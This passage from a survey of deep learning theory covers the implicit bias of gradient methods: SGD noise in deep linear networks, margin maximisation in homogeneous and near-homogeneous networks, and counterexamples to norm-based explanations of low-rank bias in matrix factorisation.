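Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and one might expect the noise to wake dormant components early. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that it mostly changes the timing. They modelled SGD as a stochastic differential equation, with whitened Gaussian inputs and fresh examples at each step, and assumed that the layers stay balanced and the singular vectors stay aligned with the target. For step size $\eta$, batch size $b$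 and label noise of variance $\sigma_q^2$, the variance of the noise in a singular value $\sigma$ with target $\mu$ accumulates at the rate

$$D(\sigma)=\frac{\eta}{b}\,L^2\left(2(\mu-\sigma)^2+\sigma_q^2\right)\sigma^{\,4-4/L} .$$

The noise shrinks with $\sigma$, which protects the dormant components. For small $\sigma$, the noise amplitude relative to the component's size, $\sqrt D/\sigma$, scales like $\sigma^{1-2/L}$. As $\sigma \to 0$, this ratio stays constant at depth 2 and vanishes at greater depth. By contrast, the random perturbations that ruined recovery in the experiments of Ma and colleagues had a fixed size.

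Without label noise, $D$ is largest when a component reaches half its target value with two layers and 60% of it with four, so a peak in the noise is a sign that the network will soon finish learning a component. The noise then fades, and the component settles at the same value as under gradient flow. With label noise, it keeps fluctuating around roughly that value, with a variance proportional to $\eta/b$. In experiments with six layers, SGD learned five components in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. The order was also the same in runs where balance and alignment held only approximately. However, the continuous model doesn't predict SGD's speed accurately. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the components, while the simulated equation took 30.

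Noise in the target changes what the network eventually learns. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) added a symmetric noise matrix $E$ to a fully observed positive semidefinite target and analysed gradient descent with every layer initialised at $\alpha I$. They measured rank by the ratio of nuclear norm to spectral norm, which they call effective rank, although it differs from the entropy-based measure used elsewhere in this subject. If $\alpha$ and the step size are small enough, the effective rank of the iterates stays close to that of the best rank-$k$ approximation of the clean target for an interval of time. Noise adds at most $2k\|E\|/\mu_1$ to the difference, where $\|E\|$ is the spectral norm of the noise and $\mu_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the clean target.

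Their numerical example has leading eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, two layers and $\alpha=0.01$. With step size 0.005, there are clear plateaus at ranks 1, 2 and 3. According to the depth-2 solution, the three components arrive at roughly 115, 215 and 920 steps. At step size 0.1 the plateaus disappear, as expected, because the update for the largest eigenvalue is then on the edge of instability.

Stronger noise made training leave the rank-2 plateau earlier. Noise also turns zero eigenvalues of the target into small positive ones, which gradient descent fits if it runs long enough. Training on a noisy, fully observed matrix therefore gives a low-rank approximation only if it is stopped early enough.

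## Margin maximisation in homogeneous networks (2019–2021)

The 2018 rank-one theorem for linear classifiers relies on a conservation law that mostly fails when a ReLU separates the layers. Lyu and Li instead relied on homogeneity, a property of many nonlinear networks, and proved that gradient flow increases the normalised margin. Later theorems about low rank in nonlinear classifiers start from this result, although the result itself does not concern rank.

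### Which networks are homogeneous

Convolutions, max-pooling, ReLU and leaky ReLU all preserve homogeneity, so a convolutional network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases is also homogeneous of order $L$.

A bias in the first layer preserves homogeneity, but a bias in any later layer breaks it. In the two-layer network $v\,\sigma(w^\top x+b)+d$, scaling all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the first term by $c^2$ but $d$ only by $c$. Skip connections also mix orders. For example, $a^\top(x+V\sigma(Wx))$ is the sum of a term of order 1 and a term of order 3. Smoothed versions of ReLU, such as GELU and softplus, do not scale by any fixed power. Normalisation layers and the softmax function have bounded outputs, so scaling up the weights before them eventually has almost no effect.

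Powers of ReLU, $\sigma(z)^k$, keep the network homogeneous and are continuously differentiable at zero for $k>1$. Theorists often use them when the kink of the ordinary ReLU complicates a proof.

The proof uses homogeneity through a single identity. Differentiating $q_i(c\theta)=c^Lq_i(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives Euler's formula for the margin of example $i$,

$$\theta^\top\nabla q_i(\theta)=L\,q_i(\theta).$$

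### The theorem and who proved which part

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) closed one gap that Lyu and Li had left a year earlier. In the table, $\ell(0)$ is the loss on one example with margin zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss.

| | Lyu and Li | Ji and Telgarsky |
|---|---|---|
| Network | homogeneous, any depth, kinks allowed | same, and definable (explained below) |
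| Loss | exponentially tailed; cross-entropy for several classes | exponential or logistic |
| Data and start | at some moment the total training loss is below $\ell(0)$ | same |
| Training | gradient flow; gradient descent if the network is twice continuously differentiable away from zero | gradient flow |
| Conclusion | the loss tends to zero, the norm to infinity, and every limit point of $\theta/\Vert\theta\Vert$ is the direction of a KKT point | $\theta/\Vert\theta\Vert$ has only one limit point, so it converges |
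| Low rank | no claim | only for deep linear networks, whose layers tend to rank one |

Once the training loss is below the threshold, the network classifies every training example correctly, because a single misclassified example would contribute at least $\ell(0)$ to the total. The theorem does not prove that training reaches the threshold, which must be shown by a separate argument or observed in a training run.

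### Why the margin rises

The argument is simplest for the exponential loss and a differentiable network with $n$ examples. Write $\rho=\|\theta\|$, and let $q_{\min}$ be the smallest margin. The example with the smallest margin can change abruptly during training, so Lyu and Li worked with a smoothed version of the normalised margin:

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\rho^L}.$$

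Since $e^{-q_{\min}}\le\mathcal L\le n\,e^{-q_{\min}}$, the smoothed margin never exceeds the true margin and is smaller by at most $\ln n/\rho^L$, which goes to zero as the weights grow.

Next comes a lower bound on the growth of the norm. By Euler's formula,

$$\tfrac12\frac{d\rho^2}{dt}=\theta^\top\dot\theta=\sum_i e^{-q_i}\,\theta^\top\nabla q_i=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;L\,\mathcal L\ln\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

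The inequality holds because every $q_i$ is at least $q_{\min}$, which is at least $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$. Once the loss is below 1, the right side is positive, so the norm must grow.

Now let $\beta$ be the angle between $\theta$ and its velocity $\dot\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L$. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, and the norm grows at the rate $\dot\rho=\|\dot\theta\|\cos\beta$, so $\|\dot\theta\|^2=\dot\rho^2(1+\tan^2\beta)$. Together with the bound on the norm, this gives

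$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\mathcal L\ln(1/\mathcal L)}\;\ge\;\frac{L\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\rho\dot\rho}=L\,\frac{\dot\rho}{\rho}\,(1+\tan^2\beta).$$

Subtracting $L\,\dot\rho/\rho$ from both sides leaves the derivative of $\ln\tilde\gamma$ on the left:

$$\frac{d\ln\tilde\gamma}{dt}\;\ge\;L\tan^2\beta\;\frac{d\ln\rho}{dt}\;\ge\;0.$$

The smoothed margin therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. This keeps the gradient from vanishing while the loss is positive, so the loss tends to zero and the norm of the weights tends to infinity.

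The KKT conditions follow by integrating the last inequality. If $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible normalised margin and $t_0$ the time at which the loss passes the threshold, then

$$\int\tan^2\beta\;d\ln\rho\;\le\;\frac1L\ln\frac{\gamma^*}{\tilde\gamma(t_0)}.$$

Since $\ln\rho$ tends to infinity but the integral is finite, $\beta$ must be close to zero at arbitrarily late times. At such times $\theta$ is almost parallel to $\sum_ie^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$, so it nearly satisfies the KKT equation with multipliers proportional to $e^{-q_i}$. The condition on inactive constraints holds in the limit because, as in logistic regression, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Lyu and Li showed that every limit point can be approached through such times and satisfies the KKT conditions exactly.

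### Convergence in direction

The integral controls $\tan^2\beta$, but the length of the path of $\theta/\rho$ is the integral of $\tan\beta$. If $\tan\beta$ shrank like $1/\ln\rho$, the first integral would be finite and the second infinite, and the direction could drift forever, as it does in Lyu and Li's circling example.

Ji and Telgarsky excluded this by assuming that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure, a class of functions that cannot oscillate infinitely often. The class contains polynomials and the exponential function and allows the usual ways of combining them, including maxima, so it covers the standard layers but not the circling example. For definable homogeneous networks, they constructed an increasing function $\Psi$ with $\Psi(0)=0$ such that, late in training, the path lengthens at most in proportion to the decrease in $\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$, where $a$ is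 the limit of the smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$. Since $\Psi(a-\tilde\gamma)$ can decrease only by a finite amount, the path has finite length and the direction converges. Earlier inequalities of this type, called Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities, could not handle ReLU kinks and the exponential loss together, so Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones, which takes up much of the paper.

If the network's gradients are also locally Lipschitz, which holds for the squared ReLU but not for ReLU, then $\beta$ itself tends to zero. This strengthens the 2018 theorem for deep linear classifiers. Each normalised layer converges to a fixed rank-one matrix $v_kv_{k-1}^\top$, and the maximum-margin result no longer needs a condition on the support vectors.

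### How long it takes

Because the smoothed margin stays between two positive constants, $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$ is proportional to $\rho^L$ up to constant factors, and the gradient norm is proportional to $\mathcal L\rho^{L-1}$. The loss therefore falls at a rate of order $\mathcal L^2(\ln(1/\mathcal L))^{2-2/L}$. Solving this equation gives Lyu and Li's rate for the loss, and the slow growth of the norm mentioned earlier follows from it. Both rates are tight up to constants:

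$$\mathcal L(t)=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{t\,(\ln t)^{2-2/L}}\right),\qquad \|\theta(t)\|=\Theta\!\left((\ln t)^{1/L}\right).$$

Between $t=10^6$ and $t=10^{12}$, the norm roughly doubles for a single layer but grows by only about 7% for ten layers.

Much less is known about how fast the direction converges. Lyu and Li also proved a finite-time guarantee that the KKT equation holds within an error $\varepsilon$ at some moment while $\ln\rho$ grows by an amount of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, this means the norm grows by a factor of $e^{100}$, which takes a time of order $\exp(e^{100L})$. The guarantee therefore has no practical use, though actual training may be far quicker.

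Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, found the exact order for one small ReLU network,

$$f(x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2),$$

trained by gradient descent with the exponential loss on the points $-1$ and $1$, with labels $-1$ and $+1$. The best decision boundary is at zero. Once the network classifies both points correctly, each neuron comes to respond to only one of them, and the boundary lies at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$. The numerator tends to a constant fixed by the initial weights, while the denominator grows like $\ln t$. If the constant is 1, the boundary is at about 0.07 when $t=10^6$ and 0.036 when $t=10^{12}$. It comes within 0.01 of the centre only at about $t=10^{43}$. For almost every start that classifies both points correctly with a small enough loss, the boundary approaches the centre at exactly the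 order $1/\ln t$. This was the first explicit lower bound of its kind for a nonlinear network.

Increasing the step size as the loss falls can make the normalised margin grow faster. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs in 2019, the margin reached about 0.0012 with this schedule and about 0.00018 with constant steps. Later theorems confirm that such schedules are faster for linear classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that very large steps could overshoot or permanently switch off neurons in ReLU networks.

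Finite steps also complicate the proof. Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent requires second derivatives, so it covers quadratic activations and ReLU raised to a power above 2, but not ReLU or leaky ReLU. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) addresses both. It studies the limit points of the normalised weights late in training and treats the randomness of the steps as a perturbation that vanishes.

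### KKT points that are not optima

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that gradient flow can converge in direction to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. Their example is a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=v_1\sigma(w_1^\top x)+v_2\sigma(w_2^\top x),$$

and two inputs, $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs with $v_1>0$, and the second is inactive on both. The gradient for the second neuron is then zero, so its weights never move. The first neuron has to fit both examples alone. Its horizontal component stays bounded, because the inputs pull it in opposite directions, while its vertical component grows without limit. Rescaled to margin 1, the limit is

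$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0.$$

Both margins are $2\cdot(2\cdot\tfrac14)=1$, the KKT conditions hold with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=2$, and the squared norm is 8.

For small $\varepsilon>0$, now compare the nearby weights

$$w_1=(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\,2-2\varepsilon),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\,0),\quad v_2=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The second neuron is now active on $x_2$. The first neuron contributes 1 to the first example and $1-2\varepsilon$ to the second, and the second neuron contributes the remaining $2\varepsilon$. Both margins are still 1, but the squared norm is $8-4\varepsilon+\tfrac{17}{4}\varepsilon^2$, or about 7.64 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the limit is not a local optimum. The global optimum uses one neuron for each input and has a squared norm of about 3.88. If the two inputs point in almost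 opposite directions, the ratio between the two norms can be arbitrarily large.

Random initialisation can produce this failure, but this is uncommon in a network this small. With independent Gaussian weights, about one initialisation in 160 satisfies the conditions, counting both orderings of the neurons.

There can be causes other than an inactive neuron. In another example, the inputs are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, all labelled $+1$, and each of four neurons starts out pointing at a different input. Gradient flow preserves these directions, and the limit has a squared norm of 8. Turning every neuron slightly clockwise lets each input activate two neurons, so the weights can shrink. If the neuron $(0,1)$ becomes $(0.1,0.9)$ and the others turn in the same way, the margins remain 1 and the squared norm falls to 7.28.

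The table lists what Vardi and colleagues proved about the limit of gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, once the training loss has fallen below 1.

| Network | Without further conditions | With a condition on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | global optimum | none needed |
| Two-layer linear, possibly with missing connections but no shared weights | may not be a local optimum | global optimum if every hidden neuron has nonzero incoming weights |
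| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | may not be a local optimum | local optimum if every example gives every hidden neuron a nonzero input; may not be global |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | may not be a local optimum | still may not be one, even with nonzero inputs to all neurons |
| Diagonal with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | may not be a local optimum | still may not be one, even with nonzero inputs to all neurons |

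Linear networks of any depth, including convolutional ones, always satisfy a weaker condition, that each layer has the smallest norm possible given the other layers. Any improvement therefore has to change at least two layers at once.

Ji and Telgarsky bounded how far the limiting margin can fall below the global maximum in two-layer networks with squared ReLU activations and fixed output signs. For inputs of length at most 1, the gap is at most $4\varepsilon$ if, at some time, every neuron is within $\varepsilon$ of its final direction and every direction in input space has a neuron of each output sign within $\varepsilon$ of it. The number of neurons needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this condition is realistic only for low-dimensional data.

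### Why a large margin does not imply low rank

In a linear network with one output, every layer has rank one when the norm of the weights is smallest. The norm of the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, with equality for a nonzero product only if every layer has rank one and neighbouring layers align.

For a two-layer ReLU network, the scaling of the neurons that minimises the squared norm without changing the network's output gives $2\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$. This sum depends on the lengths of the weight vectors but not on the angles between them, so it does not directly favour parallel neurons, and whether they end up parallel depends on the data.

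In one example, the training data are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$. Each neuron can raise only one margin, the first if its outgoing weight is positive and the second if it is negative, by at most $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$. Both margins must reach 1, so the squared norm is at least 4. The network with $w_1=(1,0)$, $v_1=1$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $v_2=-1$ attains this bound. Its first layer is the identity matrix, which has stable rank 2, the highest possible for two-dimensional inputs. A network with a rank-one first layer can also fit the data, using two neurons that point in opposite directions along $(1,-1)$, but its squared norm is at least $4\sqrt2\approx5.66$.

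When gradient flow doesn't reach the optimum, its solution can have lower or higher rank than the optimum. In the example of Vardi and colleagues, gradient flow stops at a first layer of rank 1, while the optimum has rank 2. In the earlier example with two inputs 100° apart, the optimum has rank 1 and gradient flow's solution has rank 2. Proving low rank therefore requires more than the margin theorem, such as assumptions about the data or an argument that uses depth. A later section covers when a small norm forces low rank in deep ReLU networks.

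### Networks that are nearly homogeneous

Most practical networks are not exactly homogeneous because they have biases or skip connections. In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky found that the normalised margins of the CIFAR-10 training examples stabilised in a standard DenseNet, which has both, much as they did in a version of AlexNet without biases. They left the explanation as an open problem.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, solved a large part of it. They call a network $f$ near-$M$-homogeneous if $f$ grows no faster than $\|\theta\|^M$, and both its gradient and the error in Euler's formula, $|\theta^\top\nabla f-Mf|$, grow no faster than $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$. The network $v\,\sigma(w^\top x+b)+d$ qualifies with $M=2$, because the error is $|d|$, which is at most $\|\theta\|$, while the output can grow like $\|\theta\|^2$.

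The definition covers fully connected networks with biases and ReLU, GELU or softplus activations. It also covers ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation, but it excludes networks with normalisation layers or softmax attention. The standard DenseNet in the 2020 experiment includes batch normalisation, so no proof yet covers its behaviour.

Under the weaker assumption, the training loss must be lower before the results apply. Cai and colleagues subtract a correction $p(\|\theta\|)$, a polynomial of degree at most $M-1$, from $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$ in the smoothed margin, and they require the total loss to fall below $e^{-p(\|\theta\|)}$. In the example with an output bias, $p(\|\theta\|)$ can be $\|\theta\|$. At norm 5, the total loss must be below $e^{-5}\approx0.007$, whereas the homogeneous theorem requires only a loss below 1. Once the loss is below the threshold, the corrected margin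 rises under gradient flow, the weights converge in direction, and the loss and norm follow the same rates as before with $M$ in place of $L$.

If the network's leading part, $f_H(\theta;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}f(r\theta;x)/r^M$, separates the data for some $\theta$, then a large enough multiple of $\theta$ satisfies the condition. Cai and colleagues proved the stronger claim that training reaches such a point for one small two-layer network with skip connections and leaky ReLU, trained from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

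They also showed that the limit direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem for $f_H$, but this result also requires the leading part to be continuously differentiable away from zero. ReLU networks don't meet this requirement, and neither do GELU networks, because GELU behaves like ReLU at large scales. For such networks with later-layer biases or skip connections, the theorem shows that the direction converges, but not that the limit is a KKT point. The results carry over to gradient descent with any constant step size $\eta$ if the network is twice differentiable, its second derivatives grow slowly enough, and the loss first falls below a level of order $1/\eta$. Two-layer GELU networks with both layers trained don't meet the condition on second derivatives, because the curvature near the bend grows with the outgoing weight.

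In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the KKT result to Adam and Muon, assuming convergence in direction, and found that each favours a margin measured in its own norm.

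## The conjecture refuted and greedy rank search proposed (2020)

After matrix completion experiments in 2019, Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm describes the implicit bias of matrix factorisation, at any depth. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a stronger result using a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry.

### A completion problem in which every norm grows

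The off-diagonal entries are both 1, one diagonal entry is 0, and the other is unknown:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is −1 for every $x$, so the two singular values multiply to 1, and they differ by $|x|$. At $x=0$ both equal 1, which minimises the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms but gives the maximum effective rank, 2. At $x=10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, which gives a nuclear norm of 10.2 and an effective rank of 1.06. No solution has rank 1, but the solutions come arbitrarily close to rank 1 as $|x|$ grows. A bias towards small norms would therefore keep $x$ near zero, while a bias towards low rank would send $|x|$ to infinity.

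For about half of all random starts, the sign of the determinant determines which happens. In the singular value equation for balanced networks, the exponent $2-2/L$ is at least 1 for $L\ge2$, so a positive singular value cannot reach zero in finite time, and the determinant of the end-to-end matrix never changes sign. All solutions have determinant −1, so if the determinant starts positive, the flow cannot reach a solution and can only approach the solution set at infinity.

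The loss controls how far out the flow must be. Let $\ell$ be half the sum of the squared errors, and put $s=\sqrt{2\ell}$. Every observed entry is within $s$ of its target. For $s<1$, a positive determinant then requires

$$W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}\ge(1-s)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |W_{11}|>\frac{(1-s)^2}{s}.$$

At a loss of $5\cdot10^{-5}$ the free entry exceeds 98 in absolute value, and at $5\cdot10^{-9}$ it is at least about 10,000. Every matrix norm grows with the absolute value of this entry, and so does every quasi-norm. Quasi-norms are a wider class that satisfies a weaker triangle inequality and includes $(\sum_i\sigma_i^p)^{1/p}$ for $p<1$.

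The theorem covers gradient flow on the square loss, with hidden layers at least 2 wide, from a balanced start of any size with a positive determinant. At every moment the effective rank of the end-to-end matrix is at most $1+10\sqrt\ell$, and its distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix is at most $4.3\sqrt\ell$. A random matrix with independent, symmetrically distributed entries has a positive determinant with probability ½, because changing the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant without affecting the matrix's distribution.

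The theorem does not cover negative determinants, for which the outcome can be the opposite. If the flow starts from the balanced matrix $W(0)=\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, the two off-diagonal entries rise to 1 and $x$ stays at zero, so the flow ends at the solution with the smallest norm and the highest effective rank.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss converges to zero covers only depth 2 with the start $\alpha I$, where $\alpha\le1$. In that case $x$ diverges slowly, growing like $(6t)^{1/3}$ once it is large and reaching 100 only at about $t=170{,}000$. In their experiments the free entry grew as the loss fell, from both balanced and unbalanced random starts. All runs first followed the same curve of entry size against loss, then left it at different points. Runs stayed on the curve longer with smaller steps, smaller initial weights and better balance. Greater depth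 also kept them on it longer, with the largest improvement between two layers and three.

The result does not require the observed diagonal entry to be exactly zero. Suppose it is 0.01. A flow that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data in the limit must end with $0.01x\ge1$, so $x$ is at least 100 and the nuclear norm exceeds 100. By contrast, the completion with $x=0.01$ has a nuclear norm of 2.

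Even so, Razin and Cohen point out that they had not formally refuted the 2017 conjecture, which assumes a finite limit that fits the data. The conjecture concerns positive semidefinite matrices, and the original problem has no such solution, because a zero on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix forces the rest of its row to be zero. With 0.01 in place of the zero, solutions exist, but the one with the smallest trace is the rank-1 completion $x=100$. Nuclear norm and rank therefore agree, and a formal counterexample needed a larger matrix.

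### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found one while arguing for a different description of the bias. They write $W=UU^\top$ with a square $U$ and minimise $\tfrac12f(W)$, where $f$ is convex. Their claim is that gradient flow from a vanishing start follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

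1. Begin with $W_0=0$ and no columns in $U$.
2. In phase $r$, find the top eigenvector $u_r$ of $-\nabla f(W_{r-1})$ and append the tiny column $\sqrt\varepsilon\,u_r$ to $U$.
3. Run gradient descent on all $r$ columns until it reaches a stationary point, and call the product $W_r$.
4. If $-\nabla f(W_r)$ has no positive eigenvalue, stop, because $W_r$ then minimises $f$ over all positive semidefinite matrices. Otherwise go on to phase $r+1$.

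When an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, raising the rank by one with a new column in the corresponding direction lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon\lambda/2$. Greedy low-rank learning then continues to update all the columns, whereas older greedy methods, such as Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, keep the directions they have found and refit only their coefficients. On a 20 × 20 completion problem of rank 3, greedy low-rank learning recovered the hidden matrix, but Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit and nuclear norm minimisation did not.

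The link with gradient flow is that, near zero, training acts like the power method, as Stöger and Soltanolkotabi found for matrix sensing:

$$\dot U=QU,\qquad U(t)=e^{tQ}U(0),\qquad Q=-\nabla f(0).$$

If $Q$ has eigenvalues $\mu_1>\mu_2\ge\dots$ and $W$ starts at size $\alpha$, the second component of $W$ has grown only to about $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$ by the time the first reaches order 1, as in the fully observed case. As $\alpha\to0$, all starting points that overlap with the top eigenvector lead to the same path of rank-1 matrices and differ only in how long they take to leave zero.

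The argument requires $\mu_1>0$, since otherwise the flow would not leave zero, and $\mu_1>\mu_2$. When the gap between them is narrow, $\alpha$ must be very small for the flow to be close to its limit. In one of the paper's test problems, a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of its entries observed, $\mu_1$ was 6.23 and $\mu_2$ was 5.41. The exponent is then 0.13, and leaving the second component at 0.01 requires $\alpha$ near $10^{-15}$. The proved bound is weaker still. At any fixed time after the escape, the distance to the rank-1 path is at most a constant times $\alpha^{\gamma/(2\mu_1+\gamma)}$, where $\gamma=\mu_1-\mu_2$. This exponent is 0.06 in the test problem, so reducing the bound tenfold requires an $\alpha$ about $10^{16}$ times smaller.

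### Which parts are proved

The first phase has been proved. If the gap condition holds, $f$ is analytic, and the rank-1 path stays bounded and ends at a minimiser of $f$, then gradient flow also converges to that rank-1 minimiser as training time goes to infinity and then $\alpha$ goes to zero.

If no rank-1 matrix fits the data, the path ends near a saddle. With a full-width $U$, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. The flow converges to such a saddle from a random start with probability zero, so it must leave. Li, Luo and Lyu proved that it leaves along the greedy path if the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f$ at the saddle is unique and the flow arrives with enough overlap with the corresponding eigenvector.

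They did not prove that the overlap exists. At zero it depends only on the initial weights, which one can choose at random. At a later saddle it depends on what remains of the other components after the weights have moved there from the previous saddle, and the proof does not rule out a remainder that gives no overlap. The equivalence over all phases is therefore a claim about the generic case, which excludes exceptional coincidences.

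The experiments support it. On the same test problem, gradient descent passed close to the four stationary points that the greedy algorithm visits, which have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. Smaller initial weights brought gradient descent closer to the greedy path in each of 20 random runs.

### The counterexample

For a number $R>1$, which is 100 here, the problem fixes six entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix:

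$$M=\begin{pmatrix}?&?&1&100\\?&?&100&?\\1&100&?&?\\100&?&?&?\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a positive semidefinite matrix, $m_{11}+m_{44}\ge2m_{14}=200$ and $m_{22}+m_{33}\ge2m_{23}=200$. The trace, which equals the nuclear norm, is thus at least 400. Exactly one completion attains this value:

$$M_{\text{norm}}=\begin{pmatrix}100&1&1&100\\1&100&100&1\\1&100&100&1\\100&1&1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has rank 2, with eigenvalues 202 and 198.

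A rank-1 completion has the form $vv^\top$ with $v=(a,\,100a,\,1/a,\,100/a)$. Its nuclear norm equals its trace, $10{,}001\,(a^2+1/a^2)$, which has a minimum of 20,002 at $a=1$.

To see where training goes, start with the gradient at zero. $-\nabla f(0)$ is the matrix $M$ with zeros in place of the question marks. Its two largest eigenvalues are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the gap condition holds. The top eigenvector has the form $(x,y,x,y)$ with $x$ and $y$ almost equal, and the rank-1 path keeps this form. Up to the speed of time, the path is then gradient flow in two variables on

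$$\tfrac12(x^2-1)^2+(xy-100)^2 .$$

The only stationary points are $(0,0)$, $(1,100)$ and $(-1,-100)$. The path stays bounded and has a lower loss than the origin, so it must end at one of the other two, which give the same matrix. At first $x$ and $y$ rise together, but $x$ peaks at about 7 and then falls back to 1 while $y$ climbs to 100. Therefore, as any positive definite start shrinks toward zero, gradient flow from it tends to the rank-1 completion with nuclear norm 20,002.

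This refutes the conjecture in its general form, because the limit exists and fits the data but has a nuclear norm fifty times the minimum. The proof for commuting measurements and the recovery theorems under restricted isometry still stand. The example does not rule out that training minimises some other function of the singular values, since $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$ is smaller for the rank-1 matrix than for $M_{\text{norm}}$ when $p$ is below about 0.15. The 2 × 2 problem excludes those quasi-norms as well. Neither result shows that training always finds the lowest possible rank. A greedy search can settle at a poor stationary point in one phase and end with a higher rank than necessary.

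With $R=100$ the effect appears only in the limit of vanishing initialisation. While $x^2$ is above its target of 1, a second component along $(1,0,-1,0)$ would lower the loss, so any trace of that component grows, by a factor of roughly $e^{5000}$ as $x$ falls from 7 to 1. Standard floating-point numbers cannot represent a starting point small enough to offset this growth. With $R=2$ the growth is slight, but the gap in nuclear norm is also modest, since training tends to 10 and the minimum is 8.

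### Why three or more layers tolerate a larger start

Li, Luo and Lyu also analysed deeper networks with balanced layers and an end-to-end matrix initialised at $\alpha I$. They assumed that the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(0)$ is positive, unique and at least as large as any other in absolute value. The flow again approaches a rank-1 path as $\alpha\to0$, but the other eigenvalues of the end-to-end matrix now stay of order $\alpha$.

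As in the fully observed case, the difference from depth 2 comes from the growth rates of the singular values. Near zero, the same formulas apply with the eigenvalues of $-\nabla f(0)$. For the test problem, with eigenvalues 6.23 and 5.41, they give the following starting sizes to keep the second component at 0.001 while the first grows.

| Depth | End-to-end start | Start of each layer |
|---|---|---|
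| 2 | $10^{-23}$ | $4\cdot10^{-12}$ |
| 3 | $2\cdot10^{-6}$ | 0.013 |
| 4 | $2\cdot10^{-5}$ | 0.064 |

Adding layers beyond the third helps much less, because the remainder is proportional to $\alpha$ at every depth from 3 on and only the constant changes. In the paper's experiments, deeper factorisations found low-rank solutions from initialisations around $10^{-3}$, where two layers did worse. The advantage over two layers may also grow with each phase, because each phase at depth 2 raises the remainder to a further power below 1, while at greater depth the first phase only multiplies it by a constant. Li, Luo and Lyu conjectured the same for later phases.

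If the rank-1 path leads to a solution and a further regularity condition holds, the deep flow comes within order $\alpha$ of that solution. The theorem does not cover random initialisation, for which the dynamics are more complicated.

### From saddle to saddle

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) independently gave almost the same description in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They tracked the individual weights instead of the end-to-end matrix, so they could drop the assumption of balanced layers. They conjectured that, as Gaussian initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow visits a sequence of saddles of increasing rank. Between saddles $k-1$ and $k$, it moves exactly like a network of width $k$, embedded in the wide one by adding zero weights and rotating the hidden layers.

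Jacot and colleagues proved the first step. If the loss is a twice differentiable convex function of the end-to-end matrix, and its gradient at zero has a unique largest singular value, the flow leaves zero as a network of width 1. In the limit, every weight matrix on this path has rank 1, as does their product. This happens with probability 1 for two or three layers. For more layers, they proved only that the probability is at least ½, because they could not rule out the flow getting stuck at zero or at a saddle connected to it, but they expect the true probability to be 1. With initial weights of size $\alpha$, the escape takes a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for $L > 2$ layers.

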